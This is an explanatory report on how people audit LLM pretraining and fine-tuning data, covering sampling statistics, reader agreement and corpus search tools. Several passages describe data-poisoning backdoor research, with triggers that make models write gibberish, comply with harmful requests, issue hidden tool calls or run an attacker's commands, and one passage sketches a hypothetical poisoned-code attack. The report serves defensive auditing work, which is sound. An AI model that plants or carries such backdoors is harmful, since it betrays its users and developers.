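# Visual analytics for human auditing of pretraining corpora and fine-tuning data

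## What is being audited, and what interactive tools add

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and it gets nearly all its abilities from the text its developer trains it on. Most of that text comes from the web. The rest includes scientific papers, computer code and, in the later stages of training, sample conversations for the model to imitate. Auditing the data means looking through it for material that would make the model wrong, offensive or dangerous. Developers can do this before training, to decide what to leave out, and afterwards, when a model does something they cannot explain.

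These collections are too large for anyone to read in full. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) observe in *What's In My Big Data?* that the makers of large text collections typically explain how they built them but don't document the contents. Auditors therefore use software to search, count, group and plot the data, and use the results to choose which parts to read closely.

### The stages of training and their data

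Developers train a model in stages, each with its own dataset. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, is unusually well documented. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage, and Ai2 has published the data for all of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. The text used in this stage is called the pretraining corpus. Olmo 3's corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, is 76 percent web pages by token count, and most of the rest is academic PDFs, code and mathematical pages.

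Even a "raw" web corpus has been heavily selected. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sampled from that pool by topic and estimated quality, dropping weaker pages and repeating the best ones up to seven times. Sampling changed the proportions considerably. For example, the pool holds 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and the final mix holds 152 billion. An auditor therefore has to choose which version to inspect, since a page in the pool may be missing from the final mix or repeated in it.

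Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, richer selection of data, meant to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics and coding. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens at this stage. About 58 percent of them come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, largely meaning that other language models wrote or rewrote the text. A short further stage trains the model to handle long documents.

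Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then turns the result into an assistant. Each example pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the responses for Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering.

Preference training follows, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

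The last training stage of Olmo 3 Think is reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The model writes its own answers, and a checking program or a language model (an LLM judge) grades them. This stage therefore has no fixed responses to audit, only the prompts and the grading rules.

The table gives the sizes of several of these datasets and of three older pretraining corpora that researchers have studied closely. "Instruct" is the version of Olmo 3 that answers without lengthy reasoning.

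| Dataset | Stage | Items | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Pretraining | 365 million documents | 154 billion |
| RedPajama | Pretraining | 930 million documents | 1.02 trillion |
| mC4-en | Pretraining | 3.93 billion documents | 2.70 trillion |
| Dolma 3 Mix | Pretraining | 3.87 billion documents | 5.93 trillion |
| Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | Mid-training | 236 million documents | 100 billion |
| Dolci Think SFT (7B model) | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million examples | – |
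| Dolci Instruct SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.15 million examples | – |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Preference training | 259,922 pairs | – |
| Dolci Think DPO | Preference training | 200,000 pairs | – |

The figures for C4, RedPajama and mC4-en come from Elazar and colleagues. The others come from Ettinger and colleagues, who count fine-tuning data in examples. The two teams split text into tokens differently, so their token counts are only roughly comparable.

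Dolma 3 Mix contains nearly 15,000 documents for every preference pair in Dolci Instruct DPO. Simply reading the data is still useful for the smaller sets. Ettinger and colleagues limited WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, to 35 percent of the prompts in their preference mix. They explain in a footnote that anyone who had read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

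### Harmful, mislabelled and poisoned data

Harmful data is text whose content is itself objectionable or dangerous to learn from, regardless of who put it there. For example, members of a web forum might trade advice on hiding an eating disorder from a doctor, and a crawler might copy the thread into a corpus. Anyone who opens the thread can see what is wrong with it, but it is hard to find among billions of others.

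Auditors still need context to judge an example. About 5 percent of the examples in Dolci Instruct SFT come from safety datasets, where many prompts contain requests the model should learn to refuse. A count of alarming words would flag these examples, although they belong there. Such a count could also miss text that matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that writing about AI in the training text becomes self-fulfilling, for good or ill, in the trained model's behavior. If so, an essay on treacherous machines may be worth an auditor's attention even if it contains no offensive words.

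Mislabelled examples have a label, rating or preferred response that is wrong by the dataset's own standard. Suppose a prompt asks for 15 percent of 80, and the dataset marks a response of 14 as chosen over a response of 12. Both responses are harmless as text, but the label doesn't match their content, so the auditor has to look at the responses and label together and know the right answer.

Such errors can occur without malice, because labels often come from a rule. To build Dolci Think DPO, Ettinger and colleagues took each chosen response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and each rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. This contrast is useful on average, and the team reports that it improved benchmark results. But when the small model gives the better answer, the pair trains the model to prefer the worse one.

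Poisoned data consists of examples that someone plants to give the trained model a behaviour its developer does not want. An attacker might, for instance, post several hundred answers to programming questions, all with working code and correct explanations. Whenever a question concerns one obscure file format, the code loads a software package that the attacker controls. A reader who checked the answers one at a time would probably approve them all, and the pattern appears, if at all, only when somebody compares the answers. The next section discusses how many such examples an attack needs, which affects how much an auditor must read.

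One example can fall under several of these definitions because they depend on different things: what the text contains, whether the label fits it, and why it is in the dataset. An attacker might plant hateful text or swap the labels on a few hundred pairs. An audit for hateful text or wrong labels could then remove the poisoned examples without anyone learning of the attack.

### What a display adds to a list

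Visual analytics grew out of counter-terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security wanted better ways to find a few relevant facts in masses of conflicting records. The resulting research agenda, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path*, edited by James Thomas and Kristin Cook in 2005, defines visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". Its stated aim is to support good human judgement while taking little of the analyst's time. VisMaster (2010), a European project, considered this definition too loose for what the field had become and proposed one that combines automated analysis with interactive visualisation. This report uses the term much as VisMaster does, to mean analysis in which a person steers computation through linked interactive displays. That includes a chart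 on which the auditor selects a region and a neighbouring panel lists the documents in it, but not a static chart in a report.

The best-known rule for designing such displays comes from *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman had found himself rediscovering it in ten projects. An auditor following the rule would start with the whole corpus, perhaps shown as topics with their sizes, then move in on one topic, hide the sources of no interest and open single documents. Shneiderman's full list of tasks also includes relating items, keeping a history of steps and extracting a selection for use elsewhere. He complained that most prototypes kept no history, which is a serious gap in an audit because a second person may need to retrace how the first arrived at a suspicious group.

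A list or text search is sometimes more useful than a visual display. Shneiderman himself gives the example of a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not where the city is, and who will do better with an alphabetical list than with a map. An auditor who already knows the exact phrase to look for likewise needs a search engine.

A list of documents shows proportion poorly. After reading forty documents on one topic, an auditor has little idea whether that topic makes up a tenth of the corpus or a millionth. Lists also make comparison difficult. Ettinger and colleagues chart the topics of their web pool against those of the final mix, and the two charts show how strongly the selection favours science and software. Someone who read only samples from the mix would have no reason to suspect that other topics had shrunk.

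A display can also lead an auditor to a question they did not start with. The agenda from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes the two halves of the work as "detect the expected and discover the unexpected". Elazar and colleagues plotted how many documents of each length a corpus contains and found that particular lengths were far more common than the lengths on either side. On inspection, these spikes often turned out to be near-identical text generated from a template, or documents that some earlier process had cut off at a fixed number of characters. An auditor would have had little reason to search for documents of exactly those lengths before seeing the plot.

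Research on information seeking similarly distinguishes lookup from exploratory search. In a lookup, the searcher knows what would count as an answer, types a careful query and takes the result. In exploratory search, the searcher mixes queries with browsing over many rounds to learn about a subject or investigate it, and their idea of what to look for changes as they go. Most audits need both. An auditor might browse a map of the documents, notice an odd group, read a few of its members, and then search the whole corpus for a phrase found in them.

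The size of the data is still a problem. In 1996, Shneiderman's goal was a display that responded within a tenth of a second while showing tens of thousands of items. A display of four million points could show only about one in a thousand of the documents in Dolma 3 Mix, though it could hold fifteen times the number of pairs in Dolci Instruct DPO.

Most visual analytics research on machine learning has focused on data faults other than poisoning. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, reviewed 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 and sorted what the tools do with data into six tasks: present, explore, assess, compare, generate and improve. They cite noisy labels, missing items and unbalanced distributions as the quality problems motivating this work. These problems arise by accident, whereas poisoned data can be deliberately made to look normal.

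### Counting what a search finds and misses

Many tools in later sections depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts with similar meaning get similar numbers. "I forgot my password" and "I can't log in" share few words, but good embeddings place them close together. Software can then search for texts with similar meaning even when the wording differs.

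Suppose a fine-tuning dataset holds 10,000 examples, of which 100 have a wrong label. The prevalence of the problem, meaning the share of items that have it, is 1 percent. An auditor finds one mislabeled example and asks the software to flag the 200 examples with the most similar embeddings. She reads all 200 and finds that 80 have wrong labels.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really have the problem: 80 of 200, or 40 percent.
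- **Recall** is the share of problem items that get flagged: 80 of 100, or 80 percent.

She would have found only about two wrong labels if she had read 200 examples at random, so the embedding saved her a lot of work. She can also calculate the precision exactly from what she read, but not the recall, because she does not know that the dataset had 100 wrong labels. To estimate recall, she has to read some of the 9,800 examples that the software did not flag. These contain the remaining 20 errors, or one in every 490 examples. A random sample of 490 would contain one error on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

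Web search engines mostly favor precision, since their users want a good first page of results and seldom care what else exists. Investigators usually care more about recall. An auditor looking for poisoned data can dismiss 120 false alarms in an afternoon, but 20 poisoned examples that the search misses will stay in the training set.

### Who can look

Only the developer can inspect the training data of most models. Elazar and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI and Google disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of the data behind GPT-4 and PaLM-2, then leading models. Developers of most models labeled "open source" release only the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and keep the datasets private, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*.

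Outsiders can audit only the exceptions, models whose developers release their training data. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin and Apertus, along with Olmo, as models whose developers release data throughout development. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside register, also lists the base model's training data as released and its use as documented in its *OLMo* entry, which links to the datasets. Researchers choose these models because their data are open. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what later training changes in a language model, includes Olmo and Apertus because their training data are known and their developers saved copies of the model after each stage. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* follow Olmo 3's fine-tuning recipe, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

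Auditors can also use open data as an imperfect substitute for closed data. RedPajama, for example, is an open reconstruction of the private corpus used to train Meta's LLaMA. Auditing it can suggest what LLaMA learned from, but cannot establish whether a given document was in the original corpus or reveal poisoned data that someone planted only there.

Access alone does not solve the problem either. Elazar and colleagues doubted that anyone would know where to start if OpenAI or Google handed over their data. An Ai2 guide for model builders recommends exploring training data by hand to develop an intuition for what is in it, and lists seven tools, most of them for search.

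## How much has to be read

The simplest audit needs no special software. An auditor reads a random sample of documents and counts the bad ones. How much this can reveal depends mostly on how common the problem is, and the auditor can work it out with simple arithmetic before reading anything.

### The chance of missing everything

If a problem has prevalence p in a corpus, a randomly drawn document is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n randomly drawn documents are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. When 1 percent of the documents have the problem, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 will miss it about 5 percent of the time.

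To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a problem with prevalence p, an auditor has to read n documents, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, an auditor who has read n documents and found no cases can be 95 percent confident that the prevalence is below 3/n. Finding nothing in 300 documents therefore makes a prevalence above 1 percent unlikely, but rarer problems could still be present.

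C4 has 365 million documents. If 1 percent of them have some fault, a random sample of 300 will probably include at least one faulty document. Reading the sample at 30 seconds per document takes two and a half hours. The sample size needed does not depend on the size of the corpus, so 300 documents would also be enough for a corpus ten times as large with the same fault rate.

Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents in C4, a prevalence of one in 1.46 million. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to read about 4.4 million documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. At 30 seconds each, this takes 36,500 hours, or roughly 18 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. A single poisoned document may look like ordinary web rubbish. An auditor who has to see two before noticing what they share would need to read about 6.9 million documents for the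 same chance, which takes 29 years.

When the number of bad items is fixed, the amount the auditor has to read grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. It is about 3/250 of the dataset, or 1.2 percent. The table shows how much that is for four of the datasets from the previous section.

| Dataset | Items | Items to read to see one of 250 bad ones | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
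| Dolci Instruct DPO | 259,922 pairs | 3,100 | 26 hours |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | 2.15 million examples | 26,000 | 215 hours |
| C4 | 365 million documents | 4.4 million | 18 person-years |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 3.87 billion documents | 46 million | 190 person-years |

A preference pair probably takes longer than thirty seconds to read, since the reader has to compare two responses. Even so, a small team could read enough of either fine-tuning set in a few weeks.

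### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

The figure of 250 comes from experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for instance 0.1 percent. In C4 that would be 365,000 documents, and a sample of 3,000 would probably include some of them. Planting that many would also be difficult, and would get harder as corpora grew.

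Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The poison was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the prompt contained a particular trigger, a kind of hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

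The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, on data containing a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

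Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

Experiments suggest that more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that can use software tools, with a backdoor that makes it issue hidden tool calls. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the earlier work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

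Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, then put their models through full clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the finished model run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if any of 32 attempts worked. In single runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, about 500,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20 percent, and 2,500 gave 1.4 percent. Larger models were more vulnerable at the same share of poison. An attack that needs 2,500 documents is easier to catch than one that needs 250, but someone reading C4 would still need nearly two years of work to see one of the 2,500.

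The amount of clean data can also matter. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples taught a model to answer in German whenever a certain user name appeared, but only when they were mixed with clean examples. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when all of them were. An auditor who trains a test model only on a suspicious group of examples could therefore see nothing wrong.

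For general quality, the share of bad data does matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's predictions of clean text get worse as the poisoned fraction of its training data rises, approximately following a power law. Garbled pages and spam presumably do most of their damage through their share of the corpus, which a random sample is well suited to measuring.

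### What readers have found in small samples

Small samples have a good record of finding common problems. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 single-language collections from five large multilingual datasets, three of which consist of sentences paired with their supposed translations. The team recruited 51 volunteers, together proficient in about 70 languages, and usually gave them 100 random lines from each collection. The volunteers marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. A native speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while someone using dictionaries and web searches to check an unfamiliar language might take two hours.

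Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no correct lines, and in 87 less than half the text was usable. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi. The volunteers had read at most 0.002 percent of the sentences in any dataset, but that is enough to detect faults this large. By the rule of three, finding no correct line among 100 implies that less than 3 percent of the collection is usable.

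More recent corpora look better where their makers have checked them. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) built *HPLT 3.0*, a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, and had fluent speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 documents each. Pornography came to less than 2 percent in most languages, and few documents were in the wrong language. Bosnian was the worst exception, with an estimated 66 to 75 percent of its documents in another language, mostly Serbian.

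Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers, was not among the 23. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied Kreutzer's method to the available Lombard corpora, and a native speaker read 100 examples from each. Only 12 percent of the HPLT 3.0 sample was correct, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. In CulturaX, another web corpus, 7 percent of the sample was correct, and almost all the rest was bot-written Wikipedia entries on towns and public transport stations. NLLB, a translation dataset, lists more than 8.5 million English–Lombard pairs, but only 1 percent of the sampled pairs were usable.

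Twelve correct examples in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 20 percent, and halving that margin of error would take about four times as much reading. The extra precision hardly matters here, because a corpus that is 20 percent usable still needs rebuilding.

A shortage of readers is often a more serious problem than a shortage of time. *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a web corpus for minority languages, reports a check of 653 languages, but the team could not find native speakers for all of them. They looked at no more than 20 pages per language and relied on clues such as the web address or a country's flag. A sample of 20 pages has a 95 percent chance of including a faulty page only if at least about 14 percent of the pages are faulty.

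### Sampling by source, language and date

A random sample of a whole corpus consists mostly of its most common kinds of text, so an auditor who relies on one can easily miss problems in the rest. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated that a random sentence from mC4 has a more than 63 percent chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, all of which have nearly perfect text. Of the mC4 text they audited, 93 percent was correct when weighted by sentence, but only 72 percent when each language had equal weight.

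Stratified sampling avoids this. The auditor divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The rule of three then applies within every stratum, so reading 300 documents from each language would probably expose any fault that affects 1 percent of that language. The auditor has to read more, since twenty strata need twenty samples.

The results need reweighting to describe the whole corpus. Suppose that 90 percent of a corpus comes from news sites, where 2 percent of documents are bad, and 10 percent from forums, where 30 percent are bad. An auditor who reads equal numbers from each will find 16 percent of them bad. Weighting each source by its share of the corpus gives the true figure of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 percent.

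A document's source and date can matter as much as its language. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, inspected documents in 22 languages from an earlier version of HPLT. They drew 50 documents per language from each of four groups: older and newer crawls from Common Crawl and from the Internet Archive. Fifty documents were too few to compare the groups within one language, but across all the languages combined, the newer Common Crawl pages were about half as likely as the others to contain unnatural text such as lists of goods or leftover menus. This helped the team choose crawls for the next release.

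A fault can also be concentrated in a short period. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus. A language model explored the data, and a native speaker checked its findings. Their largest discovery was a content farm whose machine-generated pages had passed the corpus's filters and made up 5.32 percent of its 26.5 million documents. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 of these pages. The farm was almost absent before 2022 but supplied 38.7 percent of one crawl from 2023, so anyone reading that crawl separately would probably find one of its pages within seven documents and could see when the problem began.

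Sampling by stratum can make even poisoned data practical to find, if the auditor guesses correctly which stratum contains it. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from one discussion site that contributes 100,000 pages. Reading 1,200 of those pages would take about ten hours and give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. If the documents came from somewhere else, the auditor would find none of them.

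### When readers disagree

All these calculations assume that a reader recognises a bad document on sight and that another reader would agree, but often neither is true. When Oepen and colleagues asked two people to judge Czech web pages, one marked 34 percent as unnatural and the other 1 percent. The published 95 percent interval for Czech is 24 to 30 percent, which contains neither reader's figure. Such an interval accounts only for chance in which documents were sampled, not for differences in what readers mean by "unnatural", which a larger sample would not remove.

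Agreement between readers depends heavily on how fine the distinctions are. Kreutzer and colleagues had people who did not know a language relabel lines already labeled by people who did. On one of the translation datasets, the two groups agreed on 66 percent of lines when they chose among six labels, and on 79 percent when they only separated correct lines from the rest. On OSCAR, a single-language dataset with simpler faults, they agreed on 98 percent even with the full set of labels. Readers had particular trouble agreeing on what counted as boilerplate.

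High agreement can also mislead when a problem is rare. Suppose two readers each flag 10 documents out of 1,000, and only 5 are the same. They agree on 99 percent of the documents but disagree about 10 of the 15 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for chance agreement and is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two readers who each flagged 1 percent of documents at random would be expected to agree on 98.02 percent of them, so kappa here is only about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

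Auditors can measure agreement by having several people read some of the same documents. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) employed two professional linguists per language. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), an audit of Basque text, brought in two more native speakers to judge 100 of its 300 documents, and hid from all readers which corpus a document came from. Šuppa and colleagues had only one reader, so they could not measure agreement. They also clarified their definition of junk after the reader had labelled 117 of 255 documents, and the reader reviewed those labels and kept them. It would have been safer to settle the definition on a small trial batch first.

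Reader error limits how low a prevalence an audit can measure. If a share p of documents is bad, and readers recognise a share s of the bad documents and wrongly flag a share f of the good ones, they will report a prevalence of about p × s + (1 − p) × f. With a true prevalence of 1 percent, readers who catch 90 percent of the bad documents and wrongly flag 2 percent of the good ones will report about 2.9 percent, however many documents they read. Automated filters have the same problem. Auditors can estimate s by planting known problems in the sample.

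Readers looking for the 250 poisoned documents in C4 would flag far more good documents than poisoned ones. Even if they wrongly flagged only one good document in a thousand, a sample of 4.4 million would produce about 4,400 false alarms and contain, on average, three poisoned documents.

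## Searching a corpus for words and phrases

An auditor reading C4 at random would need about 18 years to find one of 250 poisoned documents. If all 250 contained the same odd phrase and she knew the phrase, a search engine could find them all in under a second. A search covers the whole corpus, so it can find even very rare text, but only if someone thinks to search for it.

Search engines are fast because they use an index, a file that records in advance where words occur. Without one, a program has to read the whole text for each query. FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up 6.7 terabytes, so a program reading one gigabyte per second would need almost two hours per query.

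### Listing the documents for each word

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. Software splits every document into words and, for each word, lists the documents that contain it and the positions where it occurs. Suppose "flu" occurs in documents 2, 5 and 9, and "vaccine" in documents 5, 7 and 9. A search for both words compares the two lists and returns documents 5 and 9. A search for the phrase "flu vaccine" also checks the positions and returns only the documents where "vaccine" comes immediately after "flu".

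Most such indexes simplify words first, for example by converting capitals to lowercase and reducing "running" to "run", so that one query finds several forms of a word. The index in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) also includes an unsimplified copy of each text for searches where the exact form matters.

A common word can return millions of documents, so the software ranks them, usually with a formula called BM25. If a query word occurs f times in a document, it adds this much to the document's score:

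rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here L is the document's length, A is the average length, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of all documents in the corpus to those that contain the word. It is 6.9 for a word found in one document in a thousand, and 0.7 for a word found in half of them. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1 and ten occurrences multiply it by 1.96. The multiplier never exceeds 2.2, however often the word occurs.

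The ranking therefore favours short documents that use the query's rare words several times. A long forum thread with one dangerous paragraph may rank low, and an auditor who reads only the first page of results will miss it.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early tool for searching training data. It let anyone search all of ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus built to train the large open model BLOOM. Users could look for an exact string or get a ranked list of loosely matching documents. What's In My Big Data (WIMBD), a platform from Elazar and colleagues, uses Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine based on inverted indexes. WIMBD also has programs that go through a whole corpus to tally such things as document lengths and web addresses.

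### Sorting every position in the text

A suffix array can count any string of text, including punctuation, computer code and nonsense. It is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. Take the sentence "to be or not to be", and number its words from 1 to 6. Sorting the six positions by the text from each one to the end gives:

| Row | Starting position | Text from there to the end |
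|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. All copies of a phrase are in neighbouring rows because those rows begin with the same words. To count "to be", the software first checks a row near the middle, such as row 3, which contains "not to be". That comes before "to be" in the alphabet, so any match must be further down. Row 4 does not match but rows 5 and 6 do, so there are two copies, at positions 5 and 1.

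Each look halves the remaining rows, so the search stays short even in an enormous text. With 1.4 trillion positions, finding the first match takes about 41 looks, and finding the last takes about another 41. The software can count the matches without going through them one by one.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Their index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for the pointer to its position. Counting a phrase takes about 20 milliseconds on average, and a 1,000-token phrase takes hardly longer than a two-token one. The search also gives the location of every copy. Counts from separate indexes can be added or subtracted, so after removing documents from a corpus, an auditor can index only those documents and subtract their counts from the old totals.

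The index's main drawback is its size. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced it with an FM-index, a structure geneticists use to search DNA. It keeps only some of the suffix array's entries (one in 32 here) and a compressed, rearranged copy of the text, from which the software can work out the missing entries as needed. One machine indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days. Searches are slower, though, and rebuilding a 3,000-character document for display takes up to 4.5 seconds. Unlike the original infini-gram, the tool also cannot efficiently find documents that contain two given phrases.

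The table compares these tools with SoftMatcha 2, a search engine that also matches similar words. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built it and measured infini-gram on the same corpus.

| Tool | Text | Index | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (Altemir Marinas and colleagues) | 363 GB | 604 GB | 0.09 s for a phrase, 3.5 s with misspellings allowed |
| infini-gram | 6.7 TB | 9.9 TB | 0.011 s |
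| infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 20 TB | up to 0.4 s for a short string |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 6.7 TB | 21.6 TB, including the text | 0.0003 s exact, 0.28 s with similar words |

The times come from different machines and are only roughly comparable. The Elasticsearch times are averages on a separate index of German text, and the infini-gram and SoftMatcha 2 times are those within which 95 percent of queries finished. All of these tools return results fast enough for an auditor to try a phrase, read a few matches and try another. Storage is a bigger obstacle, since an index can take up more space than the corpus.

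### What searches have found

Some faults can be found without a search term. To find duplicates, Elazar and colleagues computed a short fingerprint of every document and counted the fingerprints that occurred more than once. They found that 49 percent of the documents in RedPajama are duplicates, as are 54 percent of those in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. RedPajama's 460 million duplicate documents contain 219 million different texts, so keeping one copy of each would remove only about 26 percent of the corpus. In OSCAR, another web corpus, the most common duplicate is a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, with 1.8 million copies. The method finds only identical texts, so it misses pages that differ by even one digit.

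Personal data often has a recognisable format, so software can search for the format instead of particular words. The WIMBD team used patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network). In mC4-en they found 6.16 billion apparent phone numbers. They read a sample of 100 and judged 66 genuine, which gives an estimate of 4.07 billion genuine numbers. The same corpus has about 201 million email addresses. The share of matches that were genuine varied widely between corpora. In The Stack, a collection of computer code, only 9 percent of the apparent phone numbers were genuine. The team could not estimate recall, the share of all genuine items that the patterns found. Names and home addresses have no fixed format to search for.

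Passwords and access keys are easier to verify, because software can try them. Truffle Security, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. They include 8,594 database logins and 223 GitHub tokens that let the holder change the owner's code. One Amazon key got there because somebody pasted code into a chatbot. A public collection of chatbot conversations captured the exchange, and about 18 copies of it now exist, so deleting the original would not remove the key.

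The company has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, and it withheld the owners' names, so outsiders cannot check most of its examples. Ayrey does acknowledge that many of the databases look like tutorials and side projects, and that the median size of one common type was only 2.8 megabytes. The total also leaves out expired keys, which a model could still memorise. Finding a key in a public dataset does not show that anyone has trained a model on it.

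Auditors also search for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well from memory. WIMBD searched four corpora for 82 test sets, counting an example as leaked if a single document contained all parts of the question. Fifteen test sets had at least 5 percent of their examples in one of the corpora. RedPajama contained every example of COPA, a test of reasoning about causes, while C4 contained 0.6 percent of them.

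Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of the strings occurred in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a web corpus with text up to 2022, 27.7 percent of the sampled questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were dirty. Newer tests also leak into corpora; a web crawl from January 2025 contained three of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The highest figure, 40.1 percent for the reading test SQuAD, is less alarming than it looks because the team searched for the passages in reading tests rather than the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which any web corpus is likely to contain. Across all the tests, however, 83 percent of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline appeared with the right answer, in the same format as in the test.

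Searches for harmful statements are harder to interpret. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed some English text, along with web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German that the SwissAI project had filtered for its language model. They searched it for lists of slurs, obscenities and common misinformation. For "vaccines cause autism", the top results include pages that make the claim, but also a parenting site and a comic "report" that deny it. A search for the insult "transtrender" brought up an investment firm called Transtrend. The number of hits is therefore a poor measure of how much harmful text a corpus contains, and someone still has to read a sample of them.

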